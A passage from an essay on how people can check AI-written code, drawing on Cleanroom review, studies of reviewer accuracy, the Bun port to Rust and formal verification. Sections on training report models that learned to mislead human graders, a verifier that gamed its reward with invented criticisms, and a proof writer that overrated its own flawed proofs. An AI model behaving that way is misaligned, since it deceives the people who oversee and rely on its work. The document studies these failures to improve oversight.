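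The −4 remains in the list, so the condition is false. The routine works on any list without two negative numbers in a row, so a tester who tried 3, −1, 2, −4 would not find the error. The fix is to increase i only when a pass deletes nothing. The model must then write a new argument that the loop ends, because i no longer increases on every pass. That argument can use the number of items from position i onward, which falls by one on each pass.

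The mistake is easy to miss because "next item" refers to the old list, while i counts positions in the new list. Teams can make such mistakes easier to see by asking for a general reason and, for each branch, an example showing the values before and after a pass.

### An author who is not a colleague

A Cleanroom author has usually attended the same meetings as the reviewers and knows their unwritten conventions. A model has only its training, its instructions and the files it can read. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows how much this can matter, although it tested AI reviewers rather than AI authors. Each experiment used five Python functions, each with one planted bug. The share of reviews that caught a given bug ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending largely on whether the code gave any sign of the rule it broke. A panel of four AI tools from different companies showed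 the same range. Five functions is a very small sample, but the explanation is hard to dispute, since no reviewer can enforce a convention without knowing it. The remedy is to write such conventions into the specification.

Writing a correctness argument also used to test the program, because a Cleanroom programmer who couldn't explain why a loop ended had a reason to redesign it. A model can produce an argument of the same length and tone for a wrong program as for a right one. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 5,000 proofs that six models wrote for mathematics competition problems. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and OpenAI's o3 produced all but five of those. Reviewers should therefore not treat the existence of an argument as evidence that the program is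 correct.

Arguments that take little effort to produce also have advantages. A team can request a second argument along different lines, or reject one repeatedly without embarrassing anyone. The limit is how many hours people have to read them.

### Training that rewards convincing arguments

Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that human graders approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If graders sometimes approve wrong answers, training can make those answers more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined this with reading questions and programming tasks. The trained models learned to exploit the graders' weaknesses and persuade them that wrong answers were correct.

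The researchers also tried a reward that depended only on correctness, which for programs meant passing every unit test. Correct answers became more common, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, graders often chose "unsure" because nothing in the reward encouraged good explanations. A developer who wants arguments that people can check apparently has to train for that as well as for correctness.

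In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make model-written solutions easier for people to check. They trained small models to judge whether solutions were correct, and larger models to write either correct or deliberately wrong solutions that the small models would accept. As training went on, people working under time limits judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the deceptive ones less accurately. Training against a weak checker can therefore make honest arguments easier for people to check, but it can also make deceptive ones harder to detect. The study used school mathematics problems, so it is unclear whether the gain extends to arguments about code.

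The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a proof writer against an AI verifier on a larger scale. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) reports that the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while citing flaws that didn't exist. The researchers trained another model to check whether the criticisms were real. That model's average quality rating for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. A correct score can therefore be based on false criticisms, and someone who looks only at the scores won't notice.

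The proof writer had a similar weakness. When asked to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made honest self-assessment 24 percent of the reward. Experts judged that the final model had fully solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. They did not assess whether this kind of training made the proofs easier for people to check.

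### Why the argument can be checked without knowing its origin

A model's argument may not describe how the model arrived at the code. The model may have reproduced a familiar routine from its training data and composed the reasons afterwards. This doesn't matter when checking a correctness condition, because whether the condition holds depends only on the code, the intended functions and the rules of the language. To judge the deletion loop, a reviewer has to know where the −4 ends up, but doesn't need to know why the model wrote "i := i + 1".

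Mathematicians are used to separating how a proof was discovered from the proof itself. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) quotes Henri Poincaré: "It is by logic that we prove, but by intuition that we discover." A proof is no less valid when it leaves out the months of false starts that came before it.

The origin of an argument matters for predicting how the model will handle its next task, or for learning whether it inserted a flaw on purpose. A correctness argument is poor evidence about either. But a deliberate flaw makes a condition false just as an accidental one does, if the specification covers the relevant behavior, such as which files the program may read.

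This reasoning holds only if reviewers follow the steps. If they accept a "yes" because the paragraph after it sounds competent, they are relying on the model's judgment, and it does matter whether the stated reason influenced the verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can lead models to reject correct code more often, or to defend wrong decisions with persuasive explanations that don't reflect how they decided.

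### Structured arguments about code

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested something close to the procedure above, with models as the reviewers. They gave a model two patches (sets of changes to a program) that AI agents had written for the same bug and asked whether both would get the same test results. Much like a Cleanroom developer, the model could read the whole program but couldn't run it or its tests. It either reasoned freely or had to fill in a template, stating what each patch changed, tracing every test through both patches and giving a counterexample if the results differed.

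One pair of patches came from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Both were meant to print the last two digits of a year. The first called "format" to write the year as four digits and then kept the last two. Reasoning freely, the model concluded that both patches would print 76 for the year 476. But "format" in that file was Django's own function, not Python's standard one, and it expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch would crash. With the template, the model searched for the definition and found this out. A Cleanroom reviewer would find the error by asking for the intended function of the routine that the line calls.

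Ugare and Chandra chose 170 pairs that were hard to tell apart. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, judged 78 percent of them correctly (about 133 pairs) when reasoning freely and 89 percent (about 151) with the template. Using the template took nearly three times as many steps.

| Pairs of patches | Right when reasoning freely | Right with the template |
|---|---|---|
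| 100 with the same test results | 78 | 93 |
| 70 with different test results | 55 | 58 |

Of the 18 additional correct answers, 15 came from the model no longer reporting differences that didn't exist. The template helped it catch only three more of the 70 real differences, so it helps a team that wants to stop wrong code much less than the overall figure suggests.

In another trial, the model compared each of 200 randomly chosen patches, half of them correct, with a known good solution. Accuracy rose from 87 to 93 percent. A patch counted as correct if it passed the tests, even if it had a fault that they missed.

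The template helped less in a search for known bugs in Java programs. With the template, Opus 4.5 found every faulty location within five guesses for 48 percent of 90 bugs, compared with 43 percent without it. Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, did no better with the template than without it.

Code reviewers would recognize the remaining errors. The model guessed what a library function did from its name, stopped tracing too early, or noticed a real difference and dismissed it as irrelevant. In one case it carefully traced five functions but missed later code that already dealt with the problem, and so gave a confident wrong answer. Ugare and Chandra graded only the final verdicts, because checking the steps would have required experts. We therefore don't know how many of the right verdicts had wrong arguments.

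### Whether people notice wrong statements

The procedure depends on people rejecting false answers, and the best recent experiment on this is discouraging. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by older OpenAI models. Each assertion stated what had to be true of the function's result, much as an intended function does. The programmers were to assume that the code was right and judge whether the assertion accurately described it.

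They accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. The worst result was for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion kept repeats from the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Only 10 percent of those who saw the assertion noticed the error. If five reviewers each had a 90 percent chance of accepting a statement like that, all five would accept it 59 percent of the time, even if their mistakes were independent.

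Some programmers also saw a comment in plain English. Comments that matched the assertion exactly brought no measurable improvement. When comments left out part of the assertion, accuracy was 54 percent, compared with 63 percent with no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments, and the programmers felt more confident than those who saw no comment.

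Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten programmers to think aloud. Of their 50 judgments, 11 were wrong. Seven of the 12 judgments that involved intuition were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. People may fall back on intuition when a problem is hard, which would explain part of the difference. The programmers usually looked for an input that would break an assertion only if they already suspected the assertion was wrong. A review team could require that search for every condition, including those that look obvious.

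These programmers had no training in functional verification, spent about two minutes on each item, and judged single statements instead of step-by-step arguments. Trained reviewers might do much better. But experience made no detectable difference to accuracy, so a team can't assume that its senior members judge more accurately.

Two other studies are relevant but don't settle the question. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that its 34 participants followed an AI's recommendation most often when it came with moderate explanation, but it didn't test whether explanations helped people spot bad recommendations. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) studied business users who were warned to distrust an AI's data analyses and had a financial incentive to do so. Its results suggest that people may judge such work more reliably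 from something other than prose, which mildly supports using tables of values.

### The missing experiment

No study seems to have compared reviewers who are given code and a correctness argument with reviewers who are given only the code. The argument might help reviewers focus on the right questions, or it might lead them to dismiss their doubts.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* suggests a design for testing explanations that would also suit correctness arguments. Researchers would train programmers in the correctness conditions and randomly assign them to three groups. All would get the same specifications and programs. The first group would get nothing else, the second would also get an ordinary explanation, and the third would also get the model's answer to each condition. Half of the programs would contain faults that models had made, and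 the arguments for these programs would be the ones the models wrote at the time. Everyone would have the same total time, because reading an argument leaves less time for reading the code.

The main result would be the share of faulty programs that each group accepted. The researchers would also have to count the correct programs that each group rejected, since a group that rejected everything would catch every fault. If arguments cut wrong acceptances from 50 to 40 percent, the researchers would need nearly 400 judgments of faulty programs per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With five faulty programs per person, they would need almost 80 programmers in each group, or more if some people are consistently better than others.

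### What graders of mathematical proofs have found

Mathematicians have checked AI-written arguments step by step much more than programmers have. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), graders assessed 11 models' proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad problems and found that they fell well short of rigor. Models have improved greatly since then, so the study is now mainly useful as a starting point.

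Thirteen judges graded the Open Proof Corpus a few months later and found 43 percent of the proofs correct. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4 percent of them. Dekoninck and colleagues inferred that each judge was wrong about 5 percent of the time. Like the estimate for Goddard's readers, this assumes that judges err independently. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the human verdicts 89 percent of the time, or 91 percent when it took a majority of five attempts, about as often as the judges agreed with each other.

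By June 2026, AI systems were being tested on problems from working mathematicians. Abouzaid and colleagues gave four systems ten unpublished problems and had 30 experts referee the results. Seven of the problems received at least one essentially correct proof. The referees often found that proofs covered routine parts in detail but rushed the hardest steps, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. If AI-written arguments about code have the same flaw, reviewers should start with the conditions they expect to be difficult, because reading pages of correct but easy answers first could make them less careful.

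The third round of the same project, in October 2026, changed the scoring. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), submissions could score anywhere from −1 to 1, and one system, Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems and scored zero on them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this scoring accounts for the burden of reading a wrong proof. A software team could borrow the idea by telling the model that "I can't show this" is an acceptable answer to a condition, so that reviewers would at least know which conditions need their attention.

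Smaller steps seem to help AI checkers too. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 proofs, ten of them invalid. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught eight of the invalid proofs. A system that checked each step against its stated grounds caught all ten but failed to verify three valid proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports that models were better at locating known errors in papers after rewriting the proofs in a more structured form. This resembles Lamport's experience with structured proofs and suggests that answers to separate correctness conditions may be easier to check than one continuous essay.

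Repeating the same kind of check is less useful. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with three AI products found no error in an early draft, but a system called OSVerify then found one that affected three places. OSVerify uses one model to propose possible errors and another to decide whether each is real, because confirming an error is easier than finding it.

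*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets rules for what OSVerify should report. OSVerify ignores typing slips and routine algebra. It flags a gap, such as a missing case or an unjustified "similarly", if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader couldn't fill it. Human reviewers of code could use much the same rules.

Liu helped develop OSVerify and write the Manin proof, so the comparison isn't impartial. Liu also reports that experts confirmed mistakes that OSVerify found in 11 mathematics papers released by OpenAI, although the main conclusions still held after revision. In tests with a deliberately weak model, when the system could reject at most 5 percent of valid research-level proofs, it caught only 58 percent of the invalid ones, compared with 36 percent for a vote among 16 separate checks.

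Extending these points about mathematical proofs to programs is an inference. A proof uses fixed definitions, while code depends on libraries whose behavior a model may have guessed. However, a team can run code, which isn't possible with most proofs.

### AI reviewers and shared errors

A team with too much to read will want models to review code as well as write it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) recounts a 2024 study in which McAleese and colleagues showed that models trained as critics caught more bugs than unaided people. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

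*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested newer models on real code changes. The five most important findings from Claude Opus 5 included 80 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was accepted and 64 percent of those that were discovered later. The study also reports that people and the model together would catch 82 percent. That seems to be the average of 100 percent for the earlier bugs, which reviewers had caught by definition, and 64 percent for the later ones, which they had missed. The 64 percent figure is more informative because it covers only bugs that reviewers missed. None of these figures covers bugs that nobody has found yet.

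Models are less dependable reviewers of their own work. In the Open Proof Corpus, three of the four models tested judged their own proofs less accurately than those of any other model. The evidence on code is mixed. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 programs they had written, all with proven security flaws, and recognized the flaws in 70. Every program was flawed, so this doesn't show how often the models would have raised false alarms. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that a review by the same model helped OpenAI's Codex but not Anthropic's Claude, possibly because Claude had already checked more while writing.

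An obvious remedy is to have a different model review the work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, a third of them code and the rest documents. One review by the model that wrote the work, in a fresh session, plus one by another company's model found 57 percent of the errors, compared with 43 percent for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer. Song also discarded one set of reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The other reviews by the original model could not be verified.

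Different models make some of the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The experiment tested writing programs, not reviewing them, but reviewers have to interpret the same ambiguous specification.

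Different models' errors can overlap more outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models mainly on multiple-choice questions and found that the more accurate ones tended to share more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent.

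Under Cleanroom's unanimity rule, an objection from any one of those 15 models would be enough to block an answer. At least one model answered correctly on 98 percent of the questions, so few errors would get past all 15. But some objections will be false, and people have to sort them out. For code, a team can require each objection to include starting data that make the condition false, as 3, −1, −4, 2 did for the deletion loop. Someone can then check the objection by running the program on those data.

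## How much human review AI-written code would need

Even people who are good at judging AI-written arguments need time to read them. Goddard's records of how staff spent their hours on NASA's first Cleanroom project can help estimate how much. Because the project's developers didn't check correctness conditions, the estimate covers only careful reading.

### About 30 lines per person-hour

| Step | Calculation | Result |
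|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 31,000 lines ÷ 4.9 lines per hour | 6,330 hours |
| Code reading | 52% of the 18% spent on coding = 9.4% | 590 hours |
| Design review | 21% of the 33% spent on design = 6.9% | 440 hours |
| All review | 590 + 440 | 1,030 hours |
| Review rate | 31,000 lines ÷ 1,030 hours | 30 lines per hour |

The shares for coding and design come from McGarry and colleagues, who also confirm the 52 percent. The rest comes from Green and colleagues, who split the design reviews into private study (15 percent of design effort) and meetings (6 percent). The two reports may have sorted hours differently, so the result is only a rough estimate. Each module had two readers and usually two or three rounds, so the estimate implies that a reader covered about 210 to 310 lines an hour on each pass, which is a believable speed.

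Checking correctness conditions would probably take longer. If reviews took two days a week, as at Ericsson, Goddard's overall pace would mean about 12 lines per person-hour of review.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, the model that did the translation. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. One engineer supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time, and the translation took 11 days.

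At 30 lines an hour, people would need about 18,000 hours to review that much code. Someone working eight hours a day for all 11 days would put in 88 hours, so finishing in that time would take about 200 reviewers.

A port keeps the old design, so leaving out design review lowers the estimate to about 10,000 hours. But the Rust version has about 780,000 lines, and reviewing all of them at 30 lines an hour would take 26,000 hours. Sumner thought three engineers could have done the port by hand in a year, or roughly 5,400 hours, so a full review at Goddard's rate would take longer than writing the code. Reviewers who can compare each file with a working original should be faster than Goddard's readers were with new code, so the estimate is probably too high for a port and more realistic for new software.

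### How Sumner checked the port

Sumner relied mainly on tests and AI reviewers. For each change, one copy of Claude wrote the code, and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Another copy then made the corrections.

Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. At first, 972 test files failed. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. Sumner also read "a lot of the code" beside the original, but not all of it. After the merge, the team had an AI tool carry out 11 rounds of security review and began running the parsers on automatically generated inputs around the clock.

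The port introduced 19 known regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a result and added a file to a list. Zig runs such checks in every build, but the compiler removes the Rust equivalent from release builds, so the file was never added in those builds. In another case, Claude left a placeholder value of 64 where the original had used 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

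Nineteen regressions in 780,000 lines is only 0.02 per KLOC, but this rate isn't comparable with Cleanroom's because Sumner started counting after the code had passed the whole test suite. The port seems to work in practice. Anthropic has used it in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, and the programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy.

This is good evidence that tests can replace most of the code reading people do when a team already has a working program to copy and a large test suite, but a team writing new software usually has neither.

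### Reviewing only the upper levels

Reviewers could save time by checking only that the main parts of a design fit together and trusting the model with the details. At Goddard, this would have saved the 590 hours of code reading, or 57 percent of the review time. But code reading found more than half of the faults, at about 1.5 per hour compared with 1.2 for design review.

Models may make fewer mistakes in the details than Goddard's programmers did, which would make this approach safer. But reviewing Bun's overall design would not have caught the placeholder of 64.

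### Sampling modules

A team could instead review some files at random and use them to judge the rest. Suppose D of N files are faulty. The chance that a random sample of n files contains none of the faulty ones is

    (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × ...   (n terms)

The team chooses n so that this chance is at most 5 percent. Bun had 1,448 Zig files averaging 370 lines, so reviewing an average file would take about 12 hours.

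| Claim at 95% confidence, if every sampled file is correct | Files to review | Person-hours | Reviewers for 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of files are faulty (72 files) | 57 | 700 | 8 |
| At most 1% are faulty (14 files) | 261 | 3,200 | 37 |
| At most one file is faulty | 1,124 | 13,900 | 158 |
| No file is faulty | 1,376 | 17,000 | 193 |

Eight reviewers could therefore support a useful claim about the port as a whole, but they would be unlikely to find one rare, severe fault. If the fault is in a single file, a sample of 57 files has a 4 percent chance of including that file, and a sample of 261 has an 18 percent chance. Even if the 19 known regressions were in 19 different files, a sample of 57 would have had a 46 percent chance of including none of them.

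The table also assumes that reviewers recognize every faulty file they read. By the earlier estimate, one round of reading by two people at Goddard missed 31 percent of individual faults. If reviewers miss faulty files at the same rate, the smaller samples need to be about 45 percent larger. The last claim becomes impossible to support, because reviewers would miss a lone faulty file 31 percent of the time even if they read everything.

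Real samples will rarely be free of faults. At the Cleanroom average of 3.3 errors per KLOC, about 70 percent of files this long would contain at least one. Sampling is therefore best for deciding whether to accept a batch of code or send it back, and it leaves faults in the unread files uncorrected.

### Ranking by risk

Reviewers can find more faults than they would in a random sample if they know where faults are likely. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores each change by how likely it is to cause trouble in service. Flagging the riskiest 10 percent of changes can catch 60 percent of those that cause incidents, so a flagged change is about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. If a score worked as well for Bun, reading the top tenth would take about 1,800 hours, or 11 days for 20 reviewers, and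 40 percent of the dangerous changes would still go unread.

Meta uses the score, along with an AI reviewer and fixed rules, to approve some changes without a person. The system has reviewed over half a million changes and merged about 330,000. The changes it reviewed were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. This shows that Meta is good at picking out safe changes, but not that automated review is as good as human review, because the system never handled a comparable set of risky changes.

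An older study at Goddard shows that reviewing only the modules that look riskiest can miss many error-prone ones. McGarry and colleagues reported on 453 modules, which the modules' programmers had classified by how many jobs each one did. Of the 90 modules that mixed several jobs, 44 percent (about 40) had high error rates, compared with 20 percent (about 37) of the 187 most focused modules. Reading the mixed modules first would have been sensible, but stopping there would have missed nearly as many error-prone modules in the most focused group as it found.

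*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that simple features, such as a change's complexity, predict very accurately which AI-written changes will take reviewers a lot of effort. This could help a manager plan people's time, but a change that is quick to review can still be dangerous, like the line that replaced 2,048 with 64, which would probably have looked harmless.

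### Asking for a shorter argument

A model can also rewrite code until the argument for its correctness is short. Sumner tried something similar when Claude began adding long comments to justify its workarounds, telling the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The problem stopped within hours. The rule takes little effort to apply, but we don't know how often Claude improved the code and how often it only removed the comment.

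Simpler data structures reportedly cut the code for the COBOL Structuring Facility to a fifth. If a model could do the same for half a million lines, reviewing the remaining 100,000 would still take about 3,600 hours, or 11 days for 40 people. Such large reductions are more likely in new code than in a port, where every rewrite risks changing behavior that users depend on.

Teams would also have to check for omissions, because the model can shorten a correctness argument by skipping the hard case or by moving the difficult code into another routine with a vague description. Reviewers should therefore add up the lengths of the arguments for all the routines that a piece of code calls, and ask for a rewrite only when the total is too high.

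### How teams review AI-written code now

Teams have responded to the extra code partly by reading less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It studied pull requests, which are sets of changes a developer submits for others to review before merging.

| Measure | Before the company's AI push | By April 2026 |
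|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number that drew a human comment still rose by about two-thirds. People were reviewing more, but the amount of code was growing faster. Meta has had similar growth. In a year, its changes became about twice as long and each developer submitted 51 percent more of them, so the amount of code per developer about tripled.

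The evidence from public projects is less consistent. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 AI-written pull requests. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, though, people took part in reviewing 30 percent of the AI-written ones and 31 percent of the human-written ones, so the kind of project may matter more than who wrote the code. About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent rather than review, but people may also read code without leaving a record.

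In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked only at merged pull requests. The share of AI-written ones that nobody had reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written code. For 40 percent of AI-written pull requests, only the developer who had asked the AI for the code examined it. AI-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. One person's reading would not satisfy Cleanroom's rules, whether or not that person counts as a reviewer.

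Nobody seems to have measured how many minutes people spend reading each change. Studies record the time until a change is merged, which includes waiting, or the number of review rounds, and a manager can't work out staffing from either. He et al. found that AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging, after allowing for size, author and month, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that AI-written changes in public projects were merged faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 percent more rounds of review, while He et al. found no difference in rounds.

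### Defects after merging

More faults might reach users if people read less of the code, but the evidence depends on what researchers count. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed flat. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that developers reversed 10.5 percent of Claude Code's pull requests within 90 days, compared with 11.5 percent of human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reversed Claude Code's individual changes 32 percent less often than human ones.

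But developers usually reverse a change only when something is obviously wrong, and they fix many other faults without reversing the change. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines in 182 public projects and recorded why developers later changed them. Developers changed AI-written and human-written lines at similar rates overall, but corrected the AI-written ones at a 46 percent higher rate. This measure is closer to a count of defects, so it deserves more weight than the reversals do. However, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) warns that the conclusions of such studies depend on the method of measurement.

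Xia and Miller also found that AI-written code needed about 6 percent more maintenance for every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of changes a project merged without review. Projects that skip review may be careless in other ways, so this doesn't prove that reading the code would have prevented the extra work. A company could test this by randomly choosing which low-risk AI-written changes get a human review, then comparing the corrections that reviewed and unreviewed changes need over the following year.

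## Leaving the proof to a machine and the specification to people

No team can read half a million lines of new code in 11 days, but a computer can check a proof that long if something else writes it. In 1987, Mills and colleagues thought automatic verification might be practical one day and saw no reason to wait for it. It is now practical for small programs. A language model writes the code and a formal proof that the code meets its specification, and a tool checks the proof. People no longer have to check the correctness conditions themselves, but they still have to decide whether the formal specification describes the program they want.

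### What the tool checks

A verified program has three parts: the specification, the code and the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026), which presents a set of problems for testing models, uses this division. The example below finds the largest number in a list and is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

    method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
      requires |a| > 0
      ensures m in a
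      ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
    {
      m := a[0];
      var i := 1;
      while i < |a|
        invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
        invariant m in a
        invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
      {
        if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
        i := i + 1;
      }
    }

Here |a| is the length of the list a, whose positions start at 0, and "==>" means "implies". The "requires" line permits only lists with at least one item. The two "ensures" lines require that the result m is in the list and that no item is larger than m. These three lines are the specification. The "invariant" lines are the part of the proof that the author must supply.

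Dafny checks that the invariants hold when the loop starts, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply both "ensures" lines once i reaches the end of the list. It also checks that the loop ends and that the program never reads outside the list. These are essentially Hoare's rules, applied by an automatic solver, and the result holds for every permitted list. If the model wrote "<" instead of ">" in the "if" line, the last invariant would fail and Dafny would reject the program. Dafny would also reject the correct program if the model left out that invariant, and the model would then have to try again.

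Verus does the same for Rust programs. In Lean, which is popular with mathematicians, the author writes commands that build the proof, and Lean checks the result. All three tools can account for the limits of computer arithmetic. If the author declares that the numbers have 32 bits, the tool also requires a proof that no sum is too large to fit, so it would have caught the binary search error that reviewers missed for decades.

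### How often models succeed

*Vericoding* means writing code and a formal proof that the code meets a formal specification. The largest test of it is *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which has more than 12,000 problems in Dafny, Verus and Lean, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the original results. Together, the models solved 82 percent of the Dafny problems, 44 percent of the Verus problems and 27 percent of the Lean problems. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best single model in Verus and Lean, solved 31 percent of the Verus problems and 18 percent of the Lean problems.

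These scores are from 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since. An older test, DafnyBench, shows how quickly such results go out of date. The model has to fill in the missing proof annotations in 782 programs. The best score at the test's release was 68 percent, and later models have done substantially better.

The most impressive formal proofs of 2026 have been in mathematics. Anthropic's system wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. By comparison, Hales (2026) recalled in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and half a million lines. A system that can write the Fermat proof should be able to prove far more about programs than GPT-5 could.

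Even so, nobody appears to have published an AI-verified software system on a similar scale. One likely reason is that new software needs a new specification, whereas mathematicians had agreed for centuries on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Models do much worse when they have to write the specification too. VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark of programming-contest problems, gives the model a description in English and requires it to produce the specification, the Rust code and the proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) cites a success rate of 5.5 percent for GPT-5.5 on 687 of these problems. The problems differ from those in the vericoding benchmark, so the comparison is rough, and newer models have overtaken GPT-5.5.

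### An empty list is in order

Suppose a team wants a routine that takes a list a and returns the same items in increasing order as a list b. It gives the model this specification:

    ensures forall j, k :: 0 <= j < k < |b| ==> b[j] <= b[k]

In words, no item in b may be larger than a later one. Dafny would accept a program that ignores a and always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

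Several of the specifications that Gerhart and Yelowitz collected had the same gap, but the programs written for them still sorted. When a model keeps trying until the tool accepts a program, there is less to ensure that the program sorts.

The most obvious corrections are not enough either. The table shows what a program could still return for the list 3, 1, 3, which should become 1, 3, 3.

| Requirement added to "b is in order" | Wrong result still allowed |
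|---|---|
| None | an empty list |
| b is as long as a | 0, 0, 0 |
| b is as long as a, and every item in b is also in a | 1, 1, 1 |
| b is as long as a, and both contain the same values | 1, 1, 3 |
| b contains each value exactly as often as a does | none |

The last requirement takes one line in Dafny, "ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)", where a multiset records how many times each value occurs. For a list of numbers, the specification is now complete. But if the items are customer records sorted by surname, a program that meets the specification may still swap two people called Smith, and only someone who knows how the company uses the list can say whether that matters.

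A specification can also require too much, but that mistake is easier to discover. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will never accept a proof of it, and the failure to prove it would eventually lead someone to recheck the statement. The sorting specification requires too little, which makes a proof easier to find, so nothing prompts anyone to recheck it.

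### Specifications that models write

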